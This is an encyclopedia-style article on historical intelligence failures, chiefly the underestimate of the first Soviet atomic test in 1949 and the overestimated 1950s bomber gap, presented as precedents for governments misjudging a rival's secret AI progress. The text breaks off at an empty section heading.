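# Intelligence failures about rivals' secret weapons programs as precedents for misjudging AI progress

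## How governments estimate what a rival keeps secret

An intelligence failure happens when a government's intelligence agencies badly misjudge a foreign threat. Many of the best-known failures concern weapons that a rival was building, or seemed to be building, in secret. The first Soviet atomic test surprised the United States in 1949. During the 1950s, American agencies expected far more Soviet bombers and missiles than the Soviet Union built, and in 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programs. Some researchers now worry about a similar mistake with artificial intelligence (AI).

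Suppose a government picks up signs that a rival is close to runaway AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that each advance brings the next one sooner. The evidence is partial: a large new data center, a few intercepted messages, a well-known engineer who has stopped publishing. If the signs are right, waiting could give the rival a lead that nobody can close, but acting on a false alarm could set off a race or a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Other governments would be making the same judgment about the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how the United States could lower the chance that a foreign government starts a preventive war to keep it from gaining a decisive advantage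 through AI.

Researchers also call the runaway process an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI able to carry out the whole research cycle, from choosing questions to testing new models, could start one without more computer chips. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the next gain slows it down.

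A bomb is easier to estimate than AI progress because it either explodes or doesn't, whereas nobody has agreed on the point at which AI research counts as running away. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where company researchers, officials and forecasters disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. Each side could explain away the evidence that the other found telling. AI research also has no equivalent of a test explosion, which gives off a shock wave and radioactive debris that a rival can detect. Toner and colleagues think that progress could accelerate enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside them. Planes and missiles can at least be counted, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Governments also ordered those weapons, whereas AI software is written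 by companies. Mitre (2025), in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, said this makes it harder for Washington to understand the technology even at home.

### From collection to an agreed judgment

Collection is the gathering of information. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for American legislators, lists the usual means: human agents, intercepted signals, overhead surveillance, and open sources such as foreign media. Analysis is deciding what the information means. In the United States, the most formal product of analysis is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which records the intelligence agencies' agreed judgment on a question, along with any dissents.

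The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear program, begins by describing how such estimates are made. The council, a body of senior analysts, manages them. A policymaker or Congress usually requests an estimate, but the council sometimes starts one itself. A senior officer then writes terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafters and the schedule. One or more analysts write a draft, and the council critiques it. Representatives of the intelligence agencies review the draft together line by line, while the clandestine service checks that no source used in the draft has since come under serious doubt. The heads of the agencies approve the estimate before it goes to the president. The process normally takes at least several months.

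*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reports that the line-by-line stage alone took several rounds of several days each for the Iran estimate. It also describes an editor who sat in on such a session in the 1990s and told an angry agency representative, who had demanded to know whom the editor represented, "I represent the English language."

The wording matters because a main judgment can carry two measures, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for all US intelligence agencies, defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent, "likely" as 55 to 80, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99. Confidence, rated high, moderate or low, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. For example, someone can have high confidence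 that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The rules forbid analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Analysts also confuse likelihood with confidence. In a 2019 research note, the National Intelligence University found that the agencies disagreed about when a judgment should be given high or low confidence, and that most of their products seemed to end up at "moderate". The note gives an invented example of a nonsensical estimate, in which analysts have low confidence in their judgment that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow. Their low confidence means the evidence is thin, so it can't support near-certainty.

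High-confidence judgments can be wrong. In May 2005 the US agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in fall 2003, and they thought it less determined than they had judged since 2005. They changed their assessment because they had collected better intelligence. Treverton recounts that a draft repeating the 2005 view was ready for final approval in June 2007 when new information led the team to resume work.

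An agency that disagrees with an estimate can put its view in the text or in a footnote. A declassified CIA document lists safeguards under which every agency may dissent from any part of an estimate and policymakers stay out of the drafting. In the Iran case, the Department of Energy and the council itself had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire weapons program. Agreement among agencies may be weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all be repeating one reading of the same reports. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 review in which senior intelligence officials found that an estimate's drafters are usually the same analysts who wrote the earlier papers it draws on.

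An NIE also covers only foreign developments and does not compare them directly with American capabilities and plans. This is awkward for AI, because judging how far behind a rival is requires knowing about both countries, and private companies hold the information about American progress.

### Capability, intention and date

An estimate of a secret weapons program may address what a rival could build with the people, materials and knowledge it has (capability), what it has decided to build (intention), or when the weapon would be ready if the work went ahead (date). An estimate can be right about one and wrong about another, and readers often take an answer to one as an answer to all three.

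In the 2007 Iran estimate, US intelligence agencies took unusual care to judge capability, intention and timing separately. They judged with high confidence that Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons if it decided to. They also judged that the weapons program had stopped in 2003, but said they did not know whether Iran intended at the time to develop a weapon. They thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, judging this unlikely before 2013.

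Readers confused the questions anyway. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and covert uranium work. This left out Iran's declared civil enrichment, which continued and was the main target of American policy. According to Treverton, the uproar over the opening sentence about a halt drowned out that footnote. President George W. Bush called the language "eye-popping", and officials campaigning for sanctions felt blindsided. Treverton thinks the estimate should have opened with a prominent warning about what it did not cover.

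A rival's intentions are harder to judge than its capabilities because leaders can change their plans quickly, while factories take years to build. The council made a similar point when it called an Iranian decision to give up nuclear weapons "inherently reversible".

With AI the difficulty may be the other way round. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with American companies in self-improving AI. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Chinese lab leaders were discussing the goal openly, and the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The ambition, at least, is public, but an outside government would have to estimate whether a company can achieve it, and how soon.

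### Common errors

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival reasons, plans and builds as one's own side does. For example, an analyst whose country tests every new missile twenty times might conclude that a rival's missile, tested only three times, must be years from use.

Worst-case bias means reporting the most dangerous possibility as if it were the most likely one. For example, a satellite photographs a new factory that could make either tractors or tanks, and analysts give the minister an estimate of how many tanks it will make.

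Politicization means bending an estimate toward what a policymaker or an agency wants, either under pressure or because the analyst guesses what would please them. For example, a minister who has promised the public a new bomber might keep sending back a modest estimate of the enemy's air force until the analysts raise it. Agencies can also have a stake in the result. The Congressional Research Service notes that institutional perspectives can shape a judgment about a foreign threat when the size of American forces depends on it. Politicization is hard to prove. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarizes an argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who asks how an outsider can tell whether a leader is checking the work or demanding a different answer. Jervis suspects that people mostly decide based on their side of the policy debate.

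Analysts make an input-based estimate when they judge a rival's progress from its materials, factories or chips instead of the finished product. For example, they work out how much uranium a rival has mined, divide by the amount one bomb needs, and report the result as a number of bombs. The Iranian dates of 2010 to 2015 were also input-based, since they concerned uranium and not a working weapon. Often no better method is available, but it goes wrong when the rival leaves its materials unused or finds a way to need less of them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends similar methods for watching Chinese AI, such as using power grid data to monitor how much energy data centers consume. If Eth and Davidson are right that runaway progress could happen without more chips, energy use might barely change when monitoring mattered most.

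### Missed warnings and false alarms

Governments can fail to see a danger that exists, which is a missed warning, or see one that does not, which is a false alarm. With the same evidence, they can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a government has suspected a rival's secret weapons program twenty times and been right ten times. In all twenty cases, analysts scored the evidence from 0 (nothing suspicious) to 10 (damning).

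| Did the rival have a program? | Scores |
|---|---|
| Yes | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 |
| No | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If the government sounds the alarm at a score of 6 or more, it misses four real programs and raises two false alarms. A nervous government that lowers the threshold to 4 misses only one program but raises five false alarms. To miss none, it must lower the threshold to 3, which means accusing seven of the ten innocent rivals. Because the scores overlap, no threshold avoids both errors. New evidence that separates the two rows would help, as would correcting a mistake, such as mirror-imaging, that had distorted the scores.

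How much evidence a government should require before treating a threat as real depends on the harm each kind of error would do, which is hard to weigh when the feared loss is total. Countries facing the same threat can reasonably set different standards. JCFA's *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007), a commentary from a Jerusalem research institute, explained that Israel, as the most likely target of an Iranian bomb, could not risk underestimating the threat. Israel therefore relied on worst-case analysis and looked at Iran's capabilities, on the grounds that outsiders can only guess at intentions. This low standard of evidence may be sensible when a government chooses it openly. It becomes worst-case bias when an analyst adopts it without saying so and the minister takes the result to be the most likely outcome.

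A false alarm can do harm even if no war follows. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had largely driven the project's lack of caution.

Governments can miss warnings for reasons other than an analyst's mistake, and a minister who receives a correct warning can still be surprised. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists deception by the rival, a belief that the event can't happen, leaders busy with something else, and offices that fail to pass on what they know.

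### Four precedents

The cases below are the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the supposed Soviet leads in bombers and then missiles during the 1950s, and Iraq's weapons programs in 2002. The 1949 test came earlier than expected, and the other three were false alarms. A weapon that turns out not to exist can upset a government's plans as much as one that appears early. Langan Riekhof and Lin class both the 1949 test and Iraq as strategic surprises, along with the Chinese company DeepSeek's unveiling of a competitive AI model in 2025.

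Declassified records for all four cases make it possible to compare what analysts wrote at the time with what the rival was really doing. The cases include three false alarms and one missed warning, but they are famous because the estimates failed, so they can't show how often agencies get such questions right. The 2007 Iran estimate also caused an uproar, but senior intelligence officials were still repeating its main findings in early 2012, and Treverton reports that later information tended to confirm them.

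## The first Soviet atomic test, 1949

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. American intelligence agencies had thought the first test would most likely come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. They had collected good evidence of a large Soviet program, including freight papers for particular rail cars, but found reasons to dismiss much of it.

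### The forecasts

The job of forecasting the Soviet bomb belonged to the Office of Reports and Estimates, the analytical office of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and, before 1947, of its predecessor. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's forecasts from October 1946, when it gave the subject one paragraph in a short paper on Soviet weapons. The analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but cautioned that looking ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork".

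In December 1947, US intelligence analysts thought it doubtful that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953, and almost certain that it could not do so before 1951. The CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Harry Truman the next forecast in July 1948. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and called mid-1950 "remotely possible". The intelligence agencies of the State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed. Analysts repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

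| Forecast | Earliest date | Most probable date | How late the earliest date was |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 | at least 4 months |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 | at least 16 months |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 | about 10 months |
| August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 | about 10 months |

Further analysis, in Steury's words, made the forecasts "more precise but less accurate". The vague range given in 1946 began only four months after the test. By 1948 the analysts had settled on a most likely date, which was nearly four years late. They had learned a good deal about the Soviet program by then, but the added precision came largely from assumptions about ore and equipment that they could not check.

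In *The Detection of Joe 1*, Northrup and Rock (1966) quote an intelligence director who complained that the December 1947 forecast was so optimistic that it would lull readers into a false sense of security. They add that the agencies had not yet accepted that it wasn't their job to give readers an "incentive to action." The forecast was indeed too optimistic, but the director was objecting to its effect on readers, and his complaint would have applied equally if the forecast had been correct.

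### The American timetable

The analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project, and they had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the Second World War began. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had meanwhile begun building closed cities for the program deep in the forests, and *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game* (Bukharin, 2004) notes that they did not appear on maps.

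Analysts could observe so little of the Soviet program that they filled the gaps with what they knew from their own countries' programs. Hillenkoetter told Truman that they still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project their information into the future.

For example, a June 1947 report judged that the Soviet Union had at best a very small pilot reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. (A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which can serve as the explosive in a bomb.) The United States took about 31 months to get from that reactor to its first test explosion in July 1945. If Soviet scientists worked as fast from June 1947, they would have a bomb in January 1950, a date the report called the "absolute lower limit".

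The Soviet reactor started on Christmas Day 1946, six months earlier than the analysts had assumed, according to *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (Lowenhaupt, 1973). Counting the American interval of thirty-one months from that date gives late July 1949, about a month before the real test. Steury argues that American experience gave no valid timetable for the Soviet program, but it would have predicted the earliest date fairly well if the analysts had known when the reactor started. The close fit may be luck, since Soviet scientists had help from spies but much poorer ore. Still, Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the estimates, calls the mistaken starting date crucial to the error in the estimated earliest date.

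Reasoning from American practice did more harm when it supplied an innocent explanation for alarming evidence. By July 1949 the agencies had signs that the Soviet Union had finished a chemical plant that looked suited to extracting plutonium, one of the last steps before a bomb. A State Department note on that month's estimate acknowledged that this supported the estimate's earliest date for a bomb, mid-1950, but added that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, "as we did during the war". This was mirror-imaging in an estimate that was supposed to err on the side of safety. Because military planners would be using it, the estimate assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably fast.

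### Ore and export controls

Analysts could not see the Soviet program, so they tried to measure its inputs, of which uranium ore seemed the easiest. Prewar geological surveys showed no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The United States had nearly all the known ore with a uranium content of 50 percent or more, while the Soviets often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2 percent. An Anglo-American trust quickly took control of sources elsewhere. From April 1946, export controls also covered equipment that might help produce uranium.

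Analysts assumed these controls were working. In March 1948 they reported that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Steury says this judgment rested heavily on that assumption, which he thinks probably also explains why forecasts for the first bomb slipped to 1953 or later.

The controls did stop some purchases. American officials blocked an order for vacuum pumps from the Soviet trading company in New York, and later halted shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel from western Germany. Lowenhaupt does not know whether this slowed work on the bomb, but is sure that it pushed Soviet industry to make more of its own equipment. Today's controls on AI chips also raise the question of whether they encourage domestic production.

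British intelligence also based its forecast on the shortage of uranium, and expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951. By 1949 Britain and the United States were estimating Soviet uranium mining together, so their agreement about ore was weaker evidence than it might have seemed.

Even if the ore figures had been right, they were better suited to estimating how many bombs the Soviet Union could build than when it would finish the first. In July 1948 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, and therefore of the number of bombs, but did not change its estimate of when the first would be finished. It now expected at most 20 bombs by 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950.

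The analysts' own figures were consistent with an early Soviet bomb. Lowenhaupt recalls that they expected two large reactors of the American type to need 200 tons of uranium to start and about 500 tons a year after that. By that estimate, a single reactor would need roughly 350 tons in its first year. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains more than 430 tons of uranium.

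### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence that the ore figures were wrong came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the works came forward in Berlin and reported that it had just begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union.

Calcium can strip the oxygen or fluorine from a uranium compound, leaving uranium metal for reactor fuel. The German atomic program had used this method during the war. American intelligence knew that Nikolaus Riehl, who had led the work, was now making uranium for the Soviets with his old team.

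By mid-January 1947, further reports had established that the Soviets had ordered 30 tons of calcium a month, so pure that the plant had to distill it. That came to 360 tons a year, about 70 to 120 times the 3 to 5 tons that American companies made annually.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the anomaly, because the American program normally made its uranium metal with magnesium, which was cheaper. A fairer test is whether ordinary industry could have used so much calcium. Wartime Bitterfeld had sold about 5 tons a month to makers of radio tubes, at 95 percent purity, and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. None of these customers needed distilled calcium, but a reactor builder did, because traces of an impurity such as boron absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. British officials surveyed industrial uses across Britain and the continent to check that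 the calcium was not a false lead.

Intelligence officers also found out where the calcium was going. A source with access to the company's records supplied papers for three rail cars of it that left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town about 40 miles east of Moscow. Intercepted mail had shown that Riehl was there. A German physicist who had gone there for a job interview reported that Riehl's team was producing uranium on a large scale. Lowenhaupt (1967), in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, adds that a ten-ton freight car of uranium ore had been going there from Czechoslovakia every ten days. Late in 1947 an American laboratory tested samples of the calcium and found them pure enough for a reactor.

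Thirty tons of calcium could make about 60 tons of uranium metal. From this, analysts naturally concluded in the June 1947 report that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. They credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which together would last less than four years at 60 tons a month. They decided that the ore could not support a project of this size and that the program was going badly.

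The analysts could have concluded instead that the Soviets had more uranium than the Americans estimated. Soviet planners knew how much uranium they had or expected to find, and had little reason to order calcium for uranium that did not exist. Lowenhaupt writes that nobody considered that "the Russians were planning in the light of full engineering information" and that the American ore estimate was too low. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains. Western analysts had no direct evidence of these mines, although they knew a German mining expert was prospecting for the Soviets in Central Asia.

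The figures conflicted until the test. In mid-1949 analysts put the stock of distilled calcium at 680 tons, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. From the ore they calculated that the Soviets probably had 850 tons and could not have more than 1,320. They therefore considered two possibilities, a single large reactor or a heavy-water reactor. According to the State Department note, they also thought that the Soviet Union was getting 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, with 470 to 700 tons of it coming from abroad, which left at most about 150 tons a year from mines in the Soviet Union, the world's largest country.

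### Why the geology prevailed

Lowenhaupt blames hubris for the decision to trust the ore figures. Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, were used to hard data and uneasy with reports from secret sources. The geological survey behind the ore figures looked scientific, while the calcium figures came from engineers who had fled west and a spy in an office.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the analysts took the calcium seriously. They sent it to a laboratory, had an American manufacturer study the Soviet specifications, and measured the plant from wartime aerial photographs. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the test, writes that the CIA's estimates office failed to consider this evidence, but the June 1947 report covered it in detail. The analysts believed the reports about calcium but doubted that the Soviets had the uranium to use it on.

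They also had evidence that the Soviet program was in trouble. Hillenkoetter mentioned in a 1948 memo that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. The evidence was consistent with a slow program that had little ore, except for the calcium.

In July 1948, more than a year before the test, the analysts learned that their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low. Six months later, they reported that the available information did not allow a reappraisal. On 24 August 1949, they wrote that the Soviets were developing ways to use low-grade ore, but said they could not estimate the scale.

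The purity of the calcium was another clue. A reactor that makes plutonium from ordinary uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. The State Department note reported "definite proof" of a large Soviet heavy water program but not even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951.

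The plutonium in the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet program, told Joseph Stalin in 1946 that the Soviets had chosen graphite because it was more expedient. A graphite reactor needs much purer uranium than a heavy water reactor does, and the Soviets had ordered calcium pure enough to make such uranium. Lowenhaupt thinks analysts missed this clue because the United States used equally pure uranium in both types of reactor, and they assumed the Soviets might do the same.

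On 29 September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He was referring to estimates of Soviet ore based entirely on prewar geology. This was a failure of analysis more than of collection. According to Lowenhaupt, by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation at Bitterfeld as the Soviets did, so more spies there would not have helped.

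### Spies, German scientists and a busy office

Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had saved the Soviet program a year or two, according to Burr. One of them was the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom British police arrested early in 1950. In July 1950, CIA analysts still did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the project. If Burr's figure is right, espionage accounts for a large part of the gap between the test and the predicted date of mid-1953.

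The Soviets could also learn a good deal without spying, because the United States had published an official account in 1945 of how it built the bomb. Above all, Soviet scientists knew that an atomic bomb would work, which the Americans had spent the war finding out. A later program can copy one approach instead of spreading its effort over several to discover whether the thing is possible. The American timetable was therefore a doubtful guide to how long the later stages of the Soviet program would take.

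By the end of 1945, British and American intelligence knew that well over a hundred technicians were gathering in the Soviet Union around a few capable German scientists. One of those scientists, Nikolaus Riehl, later received a Stalin Prize. But because analysts were confident in their estimate of the Soviet ore supply, they thought the shortage of good ore canceled out whatever the Soviets had gained from captured Germans or from spying.

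Some Americans also had a low opinion of Soviet science, and after the test they preferred explanations that did not depend on Soviet scientists being skilled. Hillenkoetter was an exception. When a senator asked him how the Soviets could have found the best method without help, he cited their high level of scientific skill.

The estimates office produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them solely about the Soviet bomb. From 1948, the Berlin blockade and the chance of a communist victory in Italy's elections took up much of its time. Its analysts were wrong about the date of the Soviet bomb, but they consistently judged, despite many alarming reports, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. Later research has supported that judgment.

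### A few months or four years

Hillenkoetter defended the forecasts before the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in October 1949. He argued that the CIA had made an "error of a few months" and said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." The committee's chairman, Brian McMahon, responded by reading the estimate that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield was more forgiving, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries.

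Hillenkoetter defended the forecast by counting from its earliest date, mid-1950, but the Soviet test came ten months before even that. He had described a bomb by mid-1950 as only remotely possible, so an official who planned for a Soviet bomb in 1953 would have read the 1948 memo correctly. His defense would be stronger if the test had come in late 1950, within the forecast range. It came before the whole range, so the agencies had misjudged what was possible as well as what was likely.

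The lost time mattered to at least one operation. In the spring of 1948 British and American officers planned to sabotage the Soviet program by adding boron to the Bitterfeld calcium. They chose a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well, so that a small amount would ruin the uranium but look like ordinary contamination. The American government supplied the boron, and the officers decided the doses. Then the plant stopped distilling calcium for about a year, and the British agent there, fearing discovery, refused to add enough boron to the undistilled metal. The officers were still waiting when the Soviets tested their bomb.

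### Alert 112

The United States learned of the test from dust in the air. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested constantly monitoring radioactivity in the upper atmosphere, as perhaps the only way to discover another country's test. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* explains that this was difficult because, although instruments had picked up fallout from American tests thousands of miles away, the people reading them had known when to look. That September General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the task to what soon became the US Air Force.

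The forecasts did not make the work look urgent. Defense officials cut the initial $30 million request to $12 million and then to $6 million. Lowenhaupt says early reports on German scientists and uranium encouraged the Air Force to start watching anyway. The intelligence therefore helped limit the damage from the forecasting error, even though it had not produced the right date.

On 3 September 1949 the Air Force found radioactivity on a filter that a weather plane had carried from Japan toward Alaska. The filter gave 85 counts a minute, which was enough for an alert because the Air Force had lowered the threshold from 100 to 50 at the start of August. A second filter from the same plane gave 153, which would have passed the old threshold too.

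This was the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The Air Force could set a low threshold because following up an alert only meant flying more planes and testing more filters. It could not have tolerated a hundred false alarms if each had led to a military mobilization.

Staff at the data center in Washington were slow to believe the result. A chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely one. By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Chemists at the contractor Tracerlab and at the Los Alamos laboratory identified the fragments of split atoms. The fragments decay at different known rates, so their proportions show when the explosion happened. British planes sampled the same air north of Scotland, and the US Navy found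 debris in rainwater.

On 9 September Hillenkoetter gave Truman a cautious first account. His *Report of Surveillance* listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause, along with a volcano, gases from an American plutonium plant and an accident at a Soviet one. A week later, while the analysis was still under way, the Defense Department's research board ordered a halt to spending on the detection program. Officials had to persuade its chairman to reverse the order.

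A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, then reviewed the findings and agreed that they were consistent with a bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened and 20 days after the first alert. Some officials wanted to wait for more chemical analysis, but Northrup and Rock report that the White House hurried because a rumor was about to become public. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, adds that the White House also wanted to announce the test before Moscow could boast about it.

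On 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, the estimates office had still not heard about it. Its analysts issued a paper that day that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

### Stalin's silence and the American response

Stalin had kept the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. Burr thinks that Truman's announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who did not know that the Americans could detect a test. Even then they did not admit to one, but let it appear that they had possessed the bomb since 1947. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* reported that officials in Washington suspected this claim was propaganda. A rival can thus hide a weapon while building it and, once it is discovered, exaggerate how long it has existed.

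The test brought the American response Stalin had hoped to avoid. In January 1950 Truman ordered work to proceed on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. In April an interagency paper called NSC 68 proposed a massive increase in military spending, partly because of the Soviet test. Burr also believes that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South that summer. The estimates office did not foresee the invasion either, and the CIA abolished the office late in 1950.

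American estimates had understated Soviet capabilities, but they soon began to overstate them and did so for much of the 1950s. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence reported that the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic bombs to the northwestern United States. But at the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons, and it did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

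## The bomber gap, 1954 to 1957

In 1953 an American military attaché saw a large new jet bomber at Ramenskoye airfield, south of Moscow. According to the CIA's history of the U-2 spy plane (1992), it looked like the Soviet equivalent of the B-52, a long-range American jet bomber that was only then going into production. NATO named the Soviet plane the Bison. Photographs from the 1954 May Day display alarmed American experts, partly because Soviet engineers had not copied the design from the West. A year later American intelligence agencies were forecasting 400 Bisons by the end of the decade, but the Soviet Union built about 100.

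The agencies had few other ways to follow Soviet bomber production. Their best photographs of the Soviet interior were still those the German air force had taken during the Second World War, and these reached only as far east as the Ural Mountains. The agencies therefore relied heavily on parades, although the Soviet government decided what flew in them.

### What flew over Moscow

In April 1955 the National Security Council, which advises the president, heard the briefing *May Day* (1955), now in the National Security Archive. The briefing reported that one Bison bomber had flown in the 1954 parade, and that observers had seen as many as ten flying in formation during rehearsals for the 1955 parade.

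A more famous display followed on 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that American attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then nine more. According to an often-told story, the same planes circled out of sight and flew past again. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says that ten Bisons seem to have passed in different formations and looked like at least twenty. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) says that ten bombers of two types made six passes and looked like sixty.

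These versions disagree about the number of planes and passes, and Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed the story. CIA analysts who doubted the high forecasts thought the Soviets might have used no trick and just flown every Bison they owned.

The display also had less effect on the agreed forecast than the story suggests. The agencies had forecast 400 Bisons eight weeks earlier, on 17 May, in the NIE *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (CIA, 1955). In March 1956 they still expected 400 by mid-1959. The Air Force's own forecast did rise after the July display, at one point to between 600 and 800.

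### From ten planes to hundreds

The Air Force inferred from the ten Bisons in the April rehearsals that at least seventeen existed, presumably allowing for planes out of service. Seventeen planes by April implied that production had started in August 1954, about a year earlier than the agencies had thought. The Air Force then projected 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957, with output rising to 13 a month. The previous forecast had been 50 in service by mid-1957.

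Most of the estimated 247 planes came from the assumption that output would grow. At only two or three planes a month, a rate that Army intelligence later thought the evidence supported, the fleet would have grown from the original seventeen to about 80 to 115 by the end of 1957.

The Air Force based its growth forecast on the Fili factory in Moscow, which made all the Bisons. Analysts measured the factory from German wartime photographs and added any extensions that attachés reported. They then calculated how many bombers it could make, assuming two shifts of workers and the most efficient possible use of the floor space.

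The analysts then applied the learning curve, a rule that American aircraft companies had devised to predict how fast output grows as workers gain experience. For example, if every doubling of the total built cuts the labor per plane by a fifth, the eightieth plane takes about half as much labor as the tenth, so the same workforce can build planes about twice as fast. They also assumed that the Soviets would open a second Bison factory once Fili reached its peak.

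This estimate was based on inputs and described what an efficient factory could produce. The American learning curve may not have applied to the Fili plant. *Time* reported in the 1950s that the Soviets had nothing comparable to the semi-automated plant in Seattle where Boeing built the B-52.

To turn possible output into a forecast, analysts also had to decide how many bombers the Soviets wanted. American studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to hit the important targets in the United States. This figure helped set the forecast because Air Force analysts were sure the Soviets intended to hit those targets. Kaplan argues that these analysts accepted whatever evidence fitted that belief.

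The agencies were fairly open about this weakness. In May 1955 they wrote that they had "no firm intelligence" on the planned mix of Soviet bombers, and that their figures assumed a major Soviet effort to build a massive intercontinental force. In March 1956 they wrote that they could not estimate the force's planned size as confidently as they wanted. A reader who saw only the totals would not have known that the buildup was an assumption rather than a finding.

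Analysts also expected Soviet designers to follow the American path. The Soviets had copied the B-29, a wartime American bomber, so analysts thought they would next build counterparts of the larger B-36 and then the B-52. When a big new plane with turboprop engines (jet engines that drive propellers) appeared in the April 1955 rehearsals, the agencies could not explain it. The Soviets already had a jet bomber in production, and the agencies thought the Soviets needed a tanker to refuel it more than a second heavy bomber. The new plane, which NATO called the Bear, became the mainstay of the Soviet heavy bomber force for the rest of the Cold War.

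### The forecasts and the count

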